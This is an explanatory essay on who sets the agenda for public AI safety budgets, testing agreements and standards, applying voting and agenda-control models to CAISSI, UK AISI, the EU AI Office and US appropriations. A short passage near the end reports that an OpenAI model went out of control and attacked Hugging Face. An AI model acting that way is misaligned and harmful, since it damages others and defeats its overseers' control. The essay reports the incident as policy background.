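# Who sets the agenda for public AI safety funding, evaluation contracts and standards

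## What does it mean to set the agenda for AI safety money, tests and standards?

Apart from passing laws, governments try to make artificial intelligence safer mainly by paying for research into its risks and how to reduce them, arranging tests of AI models, and adopting technical standards, which are documents that set out an agreed way to build, measure or monitor something. Each of these involves a visible decision, such as a minister approving a budget or a committee voting on a text, but somebody has usually decided beforehand which options will be considered.

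That earlier decision is agenda-setting, and an agenda-setter is the person or body that decides which proposals go forward. An agenda-setter need not have a vote. How much the role matters depends largely on the reversion point, which is what happens if those with a vote reject the proposal. Usually the existing budget or rule stays in place. Suppose a parliament can only accept or refuse a £20 million testing programme that most members think is badly designed. If refusal leaves the country with no tests at all, they may well accept it. If refusal leaves last year's decent £15 million programme running, they can refuse, and whoever drafts the proposal has to offer something better. Political scientists have modelled this bargain formally.

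An agenda-setter can also keep a proposal from reaching a decision at all. This power, called gatekeeping, is hard to study because an option that never comes up leaves no voting record.

### Who takes part

Legislatures create agencies by law and approve their funding. In June 2026, for example, the US House science committee advanced a bill to write the federal AI testing centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Ministries, and in the United States the White House, prepare budgets and direct the agencies under them.

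The American testing centre is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and took its present name in autumn 2026, so older documents call it CAISI. NIST describes it in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates their models and helps industry to write voluntary standards. Unusually for a testing body, it also has the job of defending American technology abroad against regulation that the US government considers burdensome.

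Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before their release, does its own research and gives grants to outside researchers. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

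The European Union's AI Office, a body of more than 125 staff within the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It has powers to evaluate models, request information and apply sanctions, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*. The strongest of these powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the office has since been able to demand documents from developers, commission independent evaluations that include access to source code, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its global annual turnover.

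Standards bodies convene the committees that write technical standards. ISO and IEC do this internationally, and CEN and CENELEC do it for Europe. A European text can become a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has cited it, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of EU law.

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do rather than by a fixed threshold of size or computing power, so anyone who writes a rule for "frontier" companies has to decide which companies it covers. Third-party evaluators, such as the British firm Apollo Research, test models that they did not build. Philanthropic funders, such as Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), pay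 for safety research and can back topics that no government programme covers.

The reversion point, meaning what remains in force if a proposal fails, differs between these places. If a proposal for compulsory federal testing fails in Washington, voluntary arrangements remain. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, treats developers' own commitments as the governance mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems. That describes the United States better than Europe, where the AI Office began to enforce the AI Act in August (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A developer that dislikes a new testing proposal in Washington can therefore be satisfied if it fails, but to escape an existing duty in Brussels, the same developer needs somebody to propose a change.

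### Five steps from a problem to a result

Decisions about money, tests and standards all involve five steps. Someone names a problem, someone drafts the options, someone pays, someone selects, and someone checks the result. One body may carry out several steps, and the order can vary.

In a grant programme, a ministry or agency sets the agenda by naming a problem and writing a call for proposals, which states the topic, who may apply and how much they may ask for. The money usually comes from taxpayers. A panel of reviewers ranks the applications, and the funder's staff later check whether the researchers did what they promised. UK AISI takes part in the early steps. It publishes a research agenda with topics such as the misuse of AI in cyber attacks and the control of models that do not behave as intended, and it says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants. A budget is the same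 kind of decision on a larger scale. In October 2026 the British government proposed to give the institute another £120 million, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Officials had settled the sum and the recipient before Parliament saw either.

Developers can also be funders. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in model credits for Britain's new biosecurity programme, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Such credits normally pay for use of the donor's own models, so a company can influence which tools applicants work with even if it never sees who applied.

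An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A government may contract an outside evaluator, or it may sign an agreement with the developer and have its own staff do the testing. The contract or agreement specifies who tests what, and on what terms.

NIST says CAISI's evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks", and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Someone more worried about a model's influence on its users' opinions would have to establish that this risk is in scope before designing any test. CAISI then does the drafting in negotiation with the companies it tests. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, and renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI enters security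 testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Outsiders cannot always read the terms. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, CBS News found in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Testing arrangements differ most in who pays for the test and who selects the tester. CAISSI's staff work on a public budget. American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 in which they agreed to hire external auditors themselves by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Each company therefore chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit. The AI Office can choose and commission an evaluator itself.

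Testing also depends on who controls access to the model. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their reviews, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. In that time UK AISI could not test the new models, even though no British official had rejected a test.

The last step, checking, requires outsiders to be able to see the results. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the American centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. A developer may still learn something from an unpublished evaluation, but voters and rival researchers learn nothing from it and cannot tell whether the tester asked the right questions.

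Standards usually take longer, and the people who draft them make many of the decisions. Companies, universities and public bodies send experts to a committee, mostly at their own expense. The committee agrees on a text, which a government may then refer to in law or in a purchasing contract. Auditors or regulators check whether companies comply. Organizations that can spare staff for years of meetings have an advantage before the committee votes.

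NIST's AI Consortium, a forum where outside organisations contribute to the measurement of AI systems, illustrates the early steps. When NIST relaunched it in 2026 with about 280 members, the agency had already chosen six task groups, including ones on testing and evaluation, documentation, and chemical and biological security. NIST offered new places to organisations with relevant skills on a first-come, first-served basis, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. No group is named for the problem of autonomous agents escaping control, so a newcomer who thinks it is the pressing one will have to fit it into one of the existing groups. FedScoop also notes that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, so outsiders cannot see which ideas members raised and dropped.

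UK AISI is taking the first two steps in quick succession. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the institute. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that the institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them. 10 Downing Street then announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that UK AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. Other governments may amend or ignore the standards, but the discussion will start from a British draft.

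### How a draft can settle the outcome

In an invented example, a ministry has £10 million for research into detecting when an AI model deceives its users. Some researchers do this by inspecting the model's internal computations, and others by designing conversations to catch it deceiving. A developer called Northgate sells software for inspecting internals. The official writing the call for proposals knows little about the subject and sensibly asks Northgate's scientists for help. The published call invites "methods for inspecting model internals, demonstrated on a commercial model".

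Twenty research groups would have applied to a call on detecting deception. Fourteen work with conversational traps, so they drop out. The other six need access to the internals of a commercial model, and only Northgate is willing to give it, to two groups it already knows. The ministry's panel of independent scientists therefore receives two applications, scores both carefully and funds the better one.

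The money was going to Northgate's method whichever application won, even though nobody on the panel did anything wrong and the file shows an open competition. The panel could have refused both applications, but then the £10 million would have gone back to the treasury, and most scientists would rather fund a decent project than none. The draft also affects the final audit. The auditor will check whether the winners improved the inspection of internals, as the call required, but probably not whether traps would have caught more lies.

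Northgate's scientists may also have been right that inspection is the better method, since a company that has spent years on it would be among the first to know. The narrow scope is a reason to examine the call more closely, but it doesn't prove that the public got a bad deal.

### When is a proposal self-serving?

A proposal is self-serving if it benefits its proposer and the public, knowing its costs and benefits, would reject it. Suppose that Northgate's call costs taxpayers £10 million and brings Northgate £3 million, because the research improves a product that it sells. If the research is worth £6 million to everyone else, the public is £4 million worse off than with no programme, and the proposal is self-serving. If the research is worth £14 million to everyone else, the public is £4 million better off and should accept the proposal. Northgate earns £3 million in both cases, so an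 observer cannot tell from its profit alone whether the proposal is self-serving.

The definition also does not cover some losses to the public. Suppose a broader call, at the same cost, would have produced research worth £20 million to the public. The narrow draft, worth £14 million, is still better than the reversion point, so an informed public would accept it if it were the only offer. It is therefore not self-serving in the sense above, but the public gets £6 million less in value than it would have from the broader call. This loss comes from gatekeeping, and a rule that only screens out bad proposals would not recover it.

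A proposal can benefit both a developer and the public. ABC News reports that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. OpenAI might gain a government tester whose approval reassures customers, and the public might gain a tester with enough staff to find dangerous flaws. Whether both benefit depends on how the centre spends the extra money and how free it is to publish unfavourable findings.

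Estimating real figures for such a case is much harder than inventing them. In its November letter, UK AISI wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. If the government's specialists cannot say how well existing methods will work, a ministry can hardly estimate the value of the next one with confidence. It will rely on people who know the models well, many of whom work for developers or used to. UK AISI's chief technology officer, who also advises the prime minister on AI, previously led the governance team at OpenAI.

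This raises worries about regulatory capture, which is policy that serves the regulated industry at the public's expense because of that industry's influence. A former employee in a senior post gives the industry a channel for influence, but also brings knowledge that the state would struggle to get otherwise. To show capture, a critic must also show that a policy left the public worse off and that industry influence produced it. A proposal that the ministry rejects is not capture, however self-serving it was.

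One way to discourage such proposals is a funding rule, which sets who pays and in what shares before anyone makes a proposal. If Northgate had known from the start that it must cover 40 per cent of any programme in its field, the £10 million call would have cost it £4 million and earned it £3 million, so it would have had no financial reason to push for the narrow scope. But Northgate would also have lost £1 million on the version worth £14 million to everyone else, so it would have had no financial reason to propose that one either.

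## Why does the power to propose matter so much?

In the Northgate example, a panel of scientists funded a narrow programme because refusing it meant funding nothing. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much a proposer can gain from such a choice when one body has a monopoly on proposals and everyone else can only vote yes or no. Economists had mostly assumed that majority voting gives the median voter, who has as many people on one side of her as on the other, what she wants. That assumption is reasonable if anyone can propose an alternative.

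### One proposer and a yes-or-no vote

Suppose three legislators vote by majority on a yearly budget for testing AI models. One wants to spend $30 million, one $50 million and one $70 million, and each dislikes a shortfall as much as an overspend of the same size. If any of them could propose any figure, $50 million would win, because two of the three prefer it to anything higher and two prefer it to anything lower.

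Now suppose that only the testing agency may propose a figure, and that it wants as much money as it can get. If the legislators reject its proposal, the budget falls to $10 million. The median legislator wants $50 million, so she will accept as much as $90 million, which is no further from her ideal than $10 million is. The agency asks for $90 million. She is indifferent and votes yes (Romer and Rosenthal break ties this way), the legislator who wants $70 million also votes yes, and the budget passes. If rejection would instead leave the budget at $40 million, only $10 million below her ideal, the agency could get no more than $60 million.

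In general, if the median legislator wants *m* and the reversion point *r* is lower, the agency can get up to *m* + (*m* − *r*), or 2*m* − *r*. Each million cut from the reversion point raises this maximum by a million, even if nobody changes their mind about testing. An agency that controls the proposal should therefore benefit from a law that would close it if the proposal were rejected.

A bad reversion point also helps a proposer that wants to spend very little. A ministry that wants a budget of $20 million can get it if the reversion is $10 million, since all three legislators prefer $20 million to $10 million, but not if the reversion is $40 million. The proposer can pick the budget it likes best from the range that the median legislator will accept, which runs from $10 million to $90 million in the first case and only from $40 million to $60 million in the second.

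The agency can no longer threaten legislators with the default once the reversion point reaches the median legislator's ideal. Suppose a majority would rather spend $50 million, but last year's budget of $55 million continues by default. No majority will approve more, but the agency can keep the $55 million by proposing nothing.

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the problem with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. If a new bridge is worth building at all, a cost-benefit analysis would choose its size without regard to the state of the old one. But the worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend, and if it is bad enough, the department can get a bridge so expensive that every voter would rather have spent less. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted a reform then before the US Congress that was meant to cut waste by making agencies justify their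 budgets from zero every five years. If Congress was too busy to review the proposals properly, a reversion point of zero would strengthen any agency that Congress was unwilling to close.

The model assumes a single vote on a single sum of money. It also assumes that everyone votes, the proposer knows what the voters want, the voters don't bargain with each other, and the law fixes a reversion point that the proposer can't change. Of the three kinds of decision about AI safety, budgets fit these assumptions most closely, because a legislature votes on a definite sum and the law determines what happens if it refuses. The fit is closest when the legislature gets a finished package late in the year and has no time to rewrite it.

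### The test in Oregon's schools

Oregon's school budgets were a good place for Romer and Rosenthal to look for this effect. A school district could raise a certain amount of tax on its own but needed a referendum to raise more. State law calculated that amount from the district's finances in 1916, plus 6 per cent a year. So half a century later, some districts had a comfortable reversion point while others had almost nothing, and no current official could change it.

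Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on school budgets for 1971–72. They estimated that a district needed a fallback budget of about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open if voters refused its proposal. Districts just below that line proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than districts just above it, after allowing for family income, the local cost of the tax and the number of children per family. The standard error implies a plausible range of roughly 4 to 25 per cent. Closure was a real threat, since schools in some districts had closed for months after voters refused a budget.

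Where the schools would have stayed open anyway, the results fit the simple model less well. A reversion point 10 per cent higher went with proposals nearly 2 per cent higher, whereas in the $50 million example a better reversion point lowers the proposal. The theory can accommodate this, because *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) had already shown that the effect could go either way when the proposer is unsure who will turn out to vote. Still, the Oregon data support the claim that a threat of closure raises budgets much more strongly than the claim that proposals fall smoothly, dollar for dollar, as the reversion point rises.

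Voters also misjudged what would happen if they refused. Districts received state grants averaging $229 per pupil whatever the result of the referendum, but Ladha and colleagues found that people voted almost as though this money did not exist. Had they known about it, nearly all of them would have seen that the schools could stay open if the referendum failed. A proposer can therefore benefit from voters' mistaken belief that the reversion point is bad, and has little reason to correct it.

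Districts being compared may have differed in some other way. Oregon later changed the rule itself, which allows a better test. From 1987 to 1990, a district that lost its referendum could still spend at least as many dollars as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this safety net sharply limited the use of the reversion point as a threat. Not every proposer seeks the largest possible budget, however. In a study of 544 districts in New York State, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed something close to what the median voter wanted.

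### When the order of votes decides the result

So far the only question has been how much to spend. Legislators also have to decide what to spend it on, and then there may be no option that beats all the others. Suppose the three legislators have four plans, A to D, for dividing a testing budget between cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of autonomous systems. They rank the plans like this:

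| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First legislator | B | A | D | C |
| Second legislator | A | D | C | B |
| Third legislator | C | B | A | D |

The chair puts A against B, then the winner against C, then that winner against D. B beats A, C beats B, and D beats C, each by two votes to one, so the legislature adopts D. Yet all three legislators prefer A, the plan they started with, to D. The chair could have made any of the other plans win by changing the order. A wins if the order is B, C, D, A; B wins if it is C, D, A, B; and C wins if it is D, A, B, C.

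McKelvey (1976) proved a general version of this result in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*. He considered options that differ in two or more respects, such as amounts of money for several purposes, and voters who prefer whatever is closest to their own ideal. Unless one option beats all the rest, which is rare, a chair who chooses the right series of votes can get from any option to any other by majority vote. McKelvey (1979) extended the result to much more general preferences in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, and showed that the final option can be one that every voter likes less than some alternative.

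These results require a chair who knows everyone's preferences and can hold as many votes as needed, and voters who choose the option they prefer in each round without considering later ones. The last condition matters a lot, because if the three legislators in the example look ahead, they will realise that choosing C in the second round means D wins in the third. The second and third legislators prefer C to B, but the third likes D least of all and so votes for B instead. B then wins. The chair still influences the result by choosing the order of the votes, but can no longer steer the legislators to a plan that all of them think is worse than A.

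Other work has also made the theorem look less alarming. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, showed that a series of votes is much easier to move towards the centre of opinion than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end somewhere central. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, pointed to procedure as a source of stability. If a legislature must settle one matter at a time, say the cybersecurity money first and the biosecurity money afterwards, the result can be stable even where votes on whole packages would keep overturning one another. Someone must still decide how to divide up the matters.

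Real committees do give people the opportunity to shape the agenda. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes a group that had to choose a fleet for its members by majority vote at a single meeting. Preliminary discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and the researchers, who were members with their own preferences, had a chance to shape the agenda for choosing among the rest. McKelvey's results apply to a legislature that votes on a package and its amendments, or to a standards committee on the occasions when it settles a clause by majority vote. They have little bearing on contracts, because an official usually scores all the bids together.

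### Dividing the money when anyone might propose

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the agency always makes the proposal. In a legislature, different members may get to propose, and Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, asked how much that power is worth to the member who holds it. In their model, members divide a fixed sum between their districts. A lottery picks one member to propose a division, and the others vote on it without amendment. If a majority agrees, the division takes effect. Otherwise, nobody gets anything yet and the lottery picks again.

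Suppose three members are dividing $30 million by majority vote. If the first proposal fails, they all have the same chances in the next round, so each can expect $10 million on average and will accept that amount now. The proposer needs only one vote besides her own, so she offers $10 million to one colleague, gives the other nothing and keeps $20 million. She keeps even more if delay reduces the money's value. For example, if waiting for another round makes it worth 10 per cent less, her colleague will accept $9 million and she keeps $21 million.

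In a legislature of *n* members, where money keeps a fraction δ (delta) of its value after each round of delay, the proposer pays δ/*n* of the total to each of (*n* − 1)/2 colleagues and keeps 1 − δ(*n* − 1)/2*n*. If the legislature has 51 very patient members, she keeps about 51 per cent of the money, and 25 allies get about 2 per cent each while the other 25 members get nothing. She gets at least half however large the legislature is.

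The lottery is fair in that every member expects an equal share before it takes place. In practice, members rarely have equal chances to propose, and being likely to propose next can hurt a member. She can hold out for a larger share, so the current proposer will seek the support of members who will accept less. Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019) showed in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* that if the members can rule out enough of the next round's possible proposers, the first proposer takes everything. They remark that rules meant to make a legislature more transparent could therefore make power in it less equal.

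In laboratory experiments, proposers get more than their allies, but they usually share more evenly than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that members ignore the past. If they can punish a greedy colleague by leaving her out of the next deal, a patient legislature of five or more could settle on practically any division, including an equal one. The model applies best when legislators are dividing research money between regions or institutes, each with its own advocate. It is a poor fit for deciding how strict a safety test should be, because the same test applies to everyone and can't be divided into shares.

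### How a question gets onto the agenda

All these models start with a question that is already up for a vote. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that political scientists who study only open decisions miss a second form of power, which people exercise by confining debate to questions that don't threaten them. One of their examples is a professor who decides to attack an old departmental policy but then says nothing at the faculty meeting, perhaps because he fears that his colleagues will think him disloyal or that he will be the only one to object.

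Critics replied that nobody can measure a decision that did not happen. A committee may never have discussed a proposal because someone powerful kept it out, or because nobody wanted it. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) partly addressed this problem by comparing similar places. East Chicago and Gary, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, both had filthy air. East Chicago passed a pollution law in 1949, while Gary, where one company, U.S. Steel, dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson found that the company had hardly needed to lobby, because people expected it to object and mostly avoided the subject. Two towns are a small sample, but researchers could make a similar comparison for AI between countries that do and don't test for a given risk.

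John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examines why some questions do reach the agenda. Kingdon interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington over four years in the late 1970s, and concluded that three streams develop more or less separately. In the problem stream, a disaster or a bad set of statistics draws officials' attention to a problem. In the policy stream, specialists work on solutions, often for years before anybody asks for them. The political stream consists of elections, changes of personnel and shifts in the public mood. Occasionally the three come together, and for a short time someone with a solution ready can attach it to a current problem. Kingdon called this a policy window.

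Kingdon also found that different people control different parts of the process. Presidents, ministers and prominent legislators do most to decide which problems the government takes up, but civil servants, academics and interest groups supply most of the alternatives. A prime minister can put the control of advanced AI at the top of the agenda and still have to choose from the options specialists have already developed. The weakness of Kingdon's account is that a policy window is much easier to recognise once it has closed, and he makes few predictions that could turn out wrong.

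In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that policy on a subject typically changes very little for years and then changes a great deal at once. A government can attend to only a few things at a time, so it leaves most subjects to small groups of specialists who broadly agree. This lasts until outsiders describe the subject in a new way, or take it to a court, committee or level of government that the specialists don't control. Their best-known case is American nuclear power. In the 1950s, a congressional committee and an agency that were both sympathetic to the industry ran the policy, and most people associated nuclear power with cheap energy. Opponents then got people to associate it with accidents and waste, and took their case to the courts, the states and other committees, where the industry had less support.

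Baumgartner and Jones assume that people have limited attention, while the formal models assume that everyone knows the options. Neither they nor Kingdon offer an equation for who gets what. All three study the stage before anyone has drafted a budget, contract or standard. Their work also gives a reason to ask which body is handling AI safety, because a developer with many contacts in a commerce ministry may have far fewer in a defence committee or a court.

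### What weakens a proposer

Legislatures can often amend the proposals they receive. In the $50 million example, if the agency asks for $90 million, someone can move to replace that with $50 million, and two of the three legislators will vote for the change. The agency's power depended on a rule against amendments, so the first step in judging a real agency's power is to find out whether such a rule exists.

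Amendments delay agreement, though. *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (Britz and Gersbach, 2026) models members dividing a fixed sum, with a randomly chosen member either endorsing each proposal, which sends it to a vote, or replacing it with her own. With 51 patient members, the proposer's share falls from 51 per cent under a plain yes-or-no vote to 27 per cent. But the proposer offers only seven colleagues enough to win their endorsement, because satisfying all fifty would cost too much, so members amend most proposals and agreement takes about six extra rounds on average. If each round halves the value of the money, even the members whom amendments should protect do slightly worse on average than under a yes-or-no vote. An experiment by Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) also found that amendments made shares more equal but lengthened delays.

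Britz and Gersbach suggest letting a small committee that represents the whole legislature amend freely, then giving the legislature a yes-or-no vote on the result. A smaller committee means a shorter delay and a more equal division. This is attractive for a technical subject like AI testing, since few legislators could draft a competent amendment. But the choice of committee members becomes very important, because an unrepresentative committee would simply be a new agenda-setter.

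Dealing with the same legislature every year can also weaken a proposer. The legislature may refuse an inflated budget once, despite the harm to itself, to get more modest requests later. Oregon voters had several chances to do this within a single year but gained little. Of the 111 districts, 42 lost their first referendum. Sixteen of these then asked for exactly the same amount, three asked for more, and only ten cut their request by more than 2 per cent. All 42 had passed a budget by the fourth vote. Ladha and colleagues suspect that the later votes brought out parents who had begun to worry about schools closing. Refusing works as a bargaining tactic only if those who refuse can hold out longer than the proposer, and parents with children at home could not.

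Rival proposers are a third check. If two agencies each want to run the testing programme and the legislature can choose between their offers, the one that asks for $90 million will lose to one that asks for $80 million. They will keep undercutting each other until they get near $50 million. Romer and Rosenthal thought competition for the setter's position might have this effect, but left open whether some of the monopoly would survive. Much depends on whether the rivals want different things, since five AI developers who all prefer light testing can submit five proposals without giving the legislature any real choice.

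A funding rule is meant to change what the proposer wants, which none of these checks does. Gersbach, Volker Hahn and Stephan Imhof have modelled one in which the group decides who pays before anyone may propose a project.

### Contracts and consensus

An official choosing a contractor also has a reversion point, even though there is no vote. Suppose a test of a new model is worth $8 million to her ministry and only one firm can carry it out. If the ministry has no alternative, the firm can charge almost $8 million. If the ministry's own staff could do a rougher test worth $3 million after costs, the firm can charge only about $5 million, because above that price the official would use her own staff. A government that employs some testers may therefore pay less for outside ones, even in years when its own testers do none of the work. The model does not apply if several firms bid. The power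 to propose then belongs mainly to whoever writes the specification, and Bachrach and Baratz are a better guide than Romer and Rosenthal to what that person might leave out.

Standards committees look for consensus, which usually means that nobody is still pressing an important objection. The strictest form of consensus, where everybody must agree, changes the results of the formal models considerably. Suppose three committee members want a standard to require 30, 50 and 70 days of testing before a company releases a model, and the usual practice is 10 days. Under majority rule, a drafter who wants as much testing as possible could get 90 days, for the same reason that the agency got $90 million. If all three must agree, she can get only 50, because the member who wants 30 days would rather keep the present 10 than accept more than 50. If the usual practice is already 40 days, she can't get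 any increase.

Unanimity also removes most of the proposer's bonus when members divide money. Suppose three members must all agree on how to divide $30 million, which loses 10 per cent of its value with each delay. By a formula in Britz and Gersbach, the proposer would get about $10.7 million and the others about $9.6 million each. Under majority rule, the proposer would get $21 million. Unanimity also prevents a chair from leading a committee round in the circles McKelvey described, because at least one step in any such circle must leave somebody worse off, and that person can refuse to take it.

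Consensus favors members who like things as they are. A company can block a standard by continuing to object, so a company that wants one has to satisfy every other member of the committee. Drafters still have considerable influence over passages that nobody disputes. A sentence in the first draft tends to stay unless a member notices it, understands its practical effect and can spare someone to argue about it at the next meeting.

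## Who decides what governments spend on AI safety?

CAISI, the American testing centre, has received $10 million a year since fiscal 2024. The chairman and senior Democrat of the House science committee, the legislator who wrote the main bill on the centre, and the president's science adviser have all said publicly that it should get more. The rules on who may put a larger figure to a vote explain the flat budget more than open opposition does.

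### Two committees and a ceiling

Congress normally funds a programme in two stages. An authorisation law sets up the programme and usually caps what Congress may spend on it. An appropriation, written by a different committee, then provides the money, normally a year at a time. CAISSI has only ever had appropriations, because the executive branch created it without a law, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

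For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the negotiators put the centre's money in a joint explanatory statement, a document that accompanies a funding bill and tells agencies how to spend. According to the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ, NIST must spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, but may spend only "up to" $10 million of it on the centre. The statement was part of a $180 billion package, described in MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*, which legislators had to accept or reject as a whole. Hardly anyone outside the negotiations had a practical chance to propose a different amount for the centre.

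The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government fund for agencies' technology projects, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A board of federal officials chooses the projects, so Congress doesn't vote on each one. The loan covers two years and brings the centre's budget this year to about $15 million.

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about five times as much. A broader draft bill that he and the Democrat Lori Trahan published in June 2026 proposed $100 million a year for three years.

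Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule. A bill may not authorise more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which is $20 million for the centre. The rule presumably exists to stop one committee from promising money that another does not intend to provide. It also gives the appropriators gatekeeping power in the strict sense, since they can keep $100 million from being considered without arguing against it.

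Reporters disagree about what happened to the larger figure. According to Roll Call, Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million when the science committee met on 25 June, then withdrew it, saying the right sum would be clearer once the bill was ready for the House floor. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the same account and adds that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported the amendment. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, writes that the ceiling stopped amendments before anyone could formally introduce them.

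The first account is probably more accurate about what happened at the meeting, because the meeting was public and two outlets agree on it. The second may still explain why Obernolte gave way. Members of Congress often offer an amendment only to make a speech about it, and withdraw it when a vote would cause trouble later. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, hinted at such trouble when he said he wanted more money for the centre, but not in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill".

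On either account, the committee unanimously approved $20 million without ever voting on $100 million, though Obernolte, Babin and Lofgren had all said they wanted more than $20 million. As in Romer and Rosenthal's model, a member who wanted $100 million still had reason to prefer $20 million to the current $10 million. The unanimous vote is therefore poor evidence of what the members thought the centre needed.

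Another argument at the same meeting left an unusually clear record of gatekeeping. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to amend a bill on data centres so that NIST would study how their energy and water use affects nearby communities. She said the majority had threatened to withdraw the bill if she offered the amendment, so she didn't. Babin replied that he encouraged debate, but that members should not assume the committee would consider every idea. If Rivas had not spoken up, the official record would show only that nobody had offered the amendment.

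### An attack on Hugging Face and the months after it

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that provides tools for building and sharing AI models. At a hearing the next day, Obernolte said that the incident underlined the urgency of the centre's work and that the right budget would prove to be "closer to $100 million a year". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that the centre needed more resources. According to FedScoop, he explained that testing specialists can easily earn more in the private sector.

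In January, Kratsios told the same committee that the most important thing was for the centre to concentrate on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. By July, he was describing model testing as important work that required money.

The attack opened what Kingdon would call a policy window, and Obernolte already had a solution, having published his $100 million figure seven weeks earlier. Members of the House also proposed one on 23 July, when they unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The attack supported the case for either approach, and perhaps for both, but it did not show that a better-funded testing centre would have prevented it. CAISSI tests models under voluntary agreements, so to make a difference it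 would have needed access to the right model at the right time and a developer willing to act on its findings.

Congress has done little about the centre's funding since then. None of the AI bills that the science committee approved had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the*). The House leadership controls the floor timetable and publishes conditions that a bill should meet. One condition is that a new programme must have an end date (House Majority Leader, *119th Congress Floor Protocols*). A bill that doesn't meet these conditions can still pass committee, but may then wait indefinitely.

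Obernolte and Trahan had already divided their 269-page draft, because as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight committees, any of which could have held it up. Saxena reports that Obernolte now hopes to recombine the pieces for a vote in December. The original draft's most disputed provision would have blocked states from regulating how developers build AI models, initially for three years. If the combined bill includes that provision, legislators who want a larger testing centre will also have to accept the ban on those state laws.

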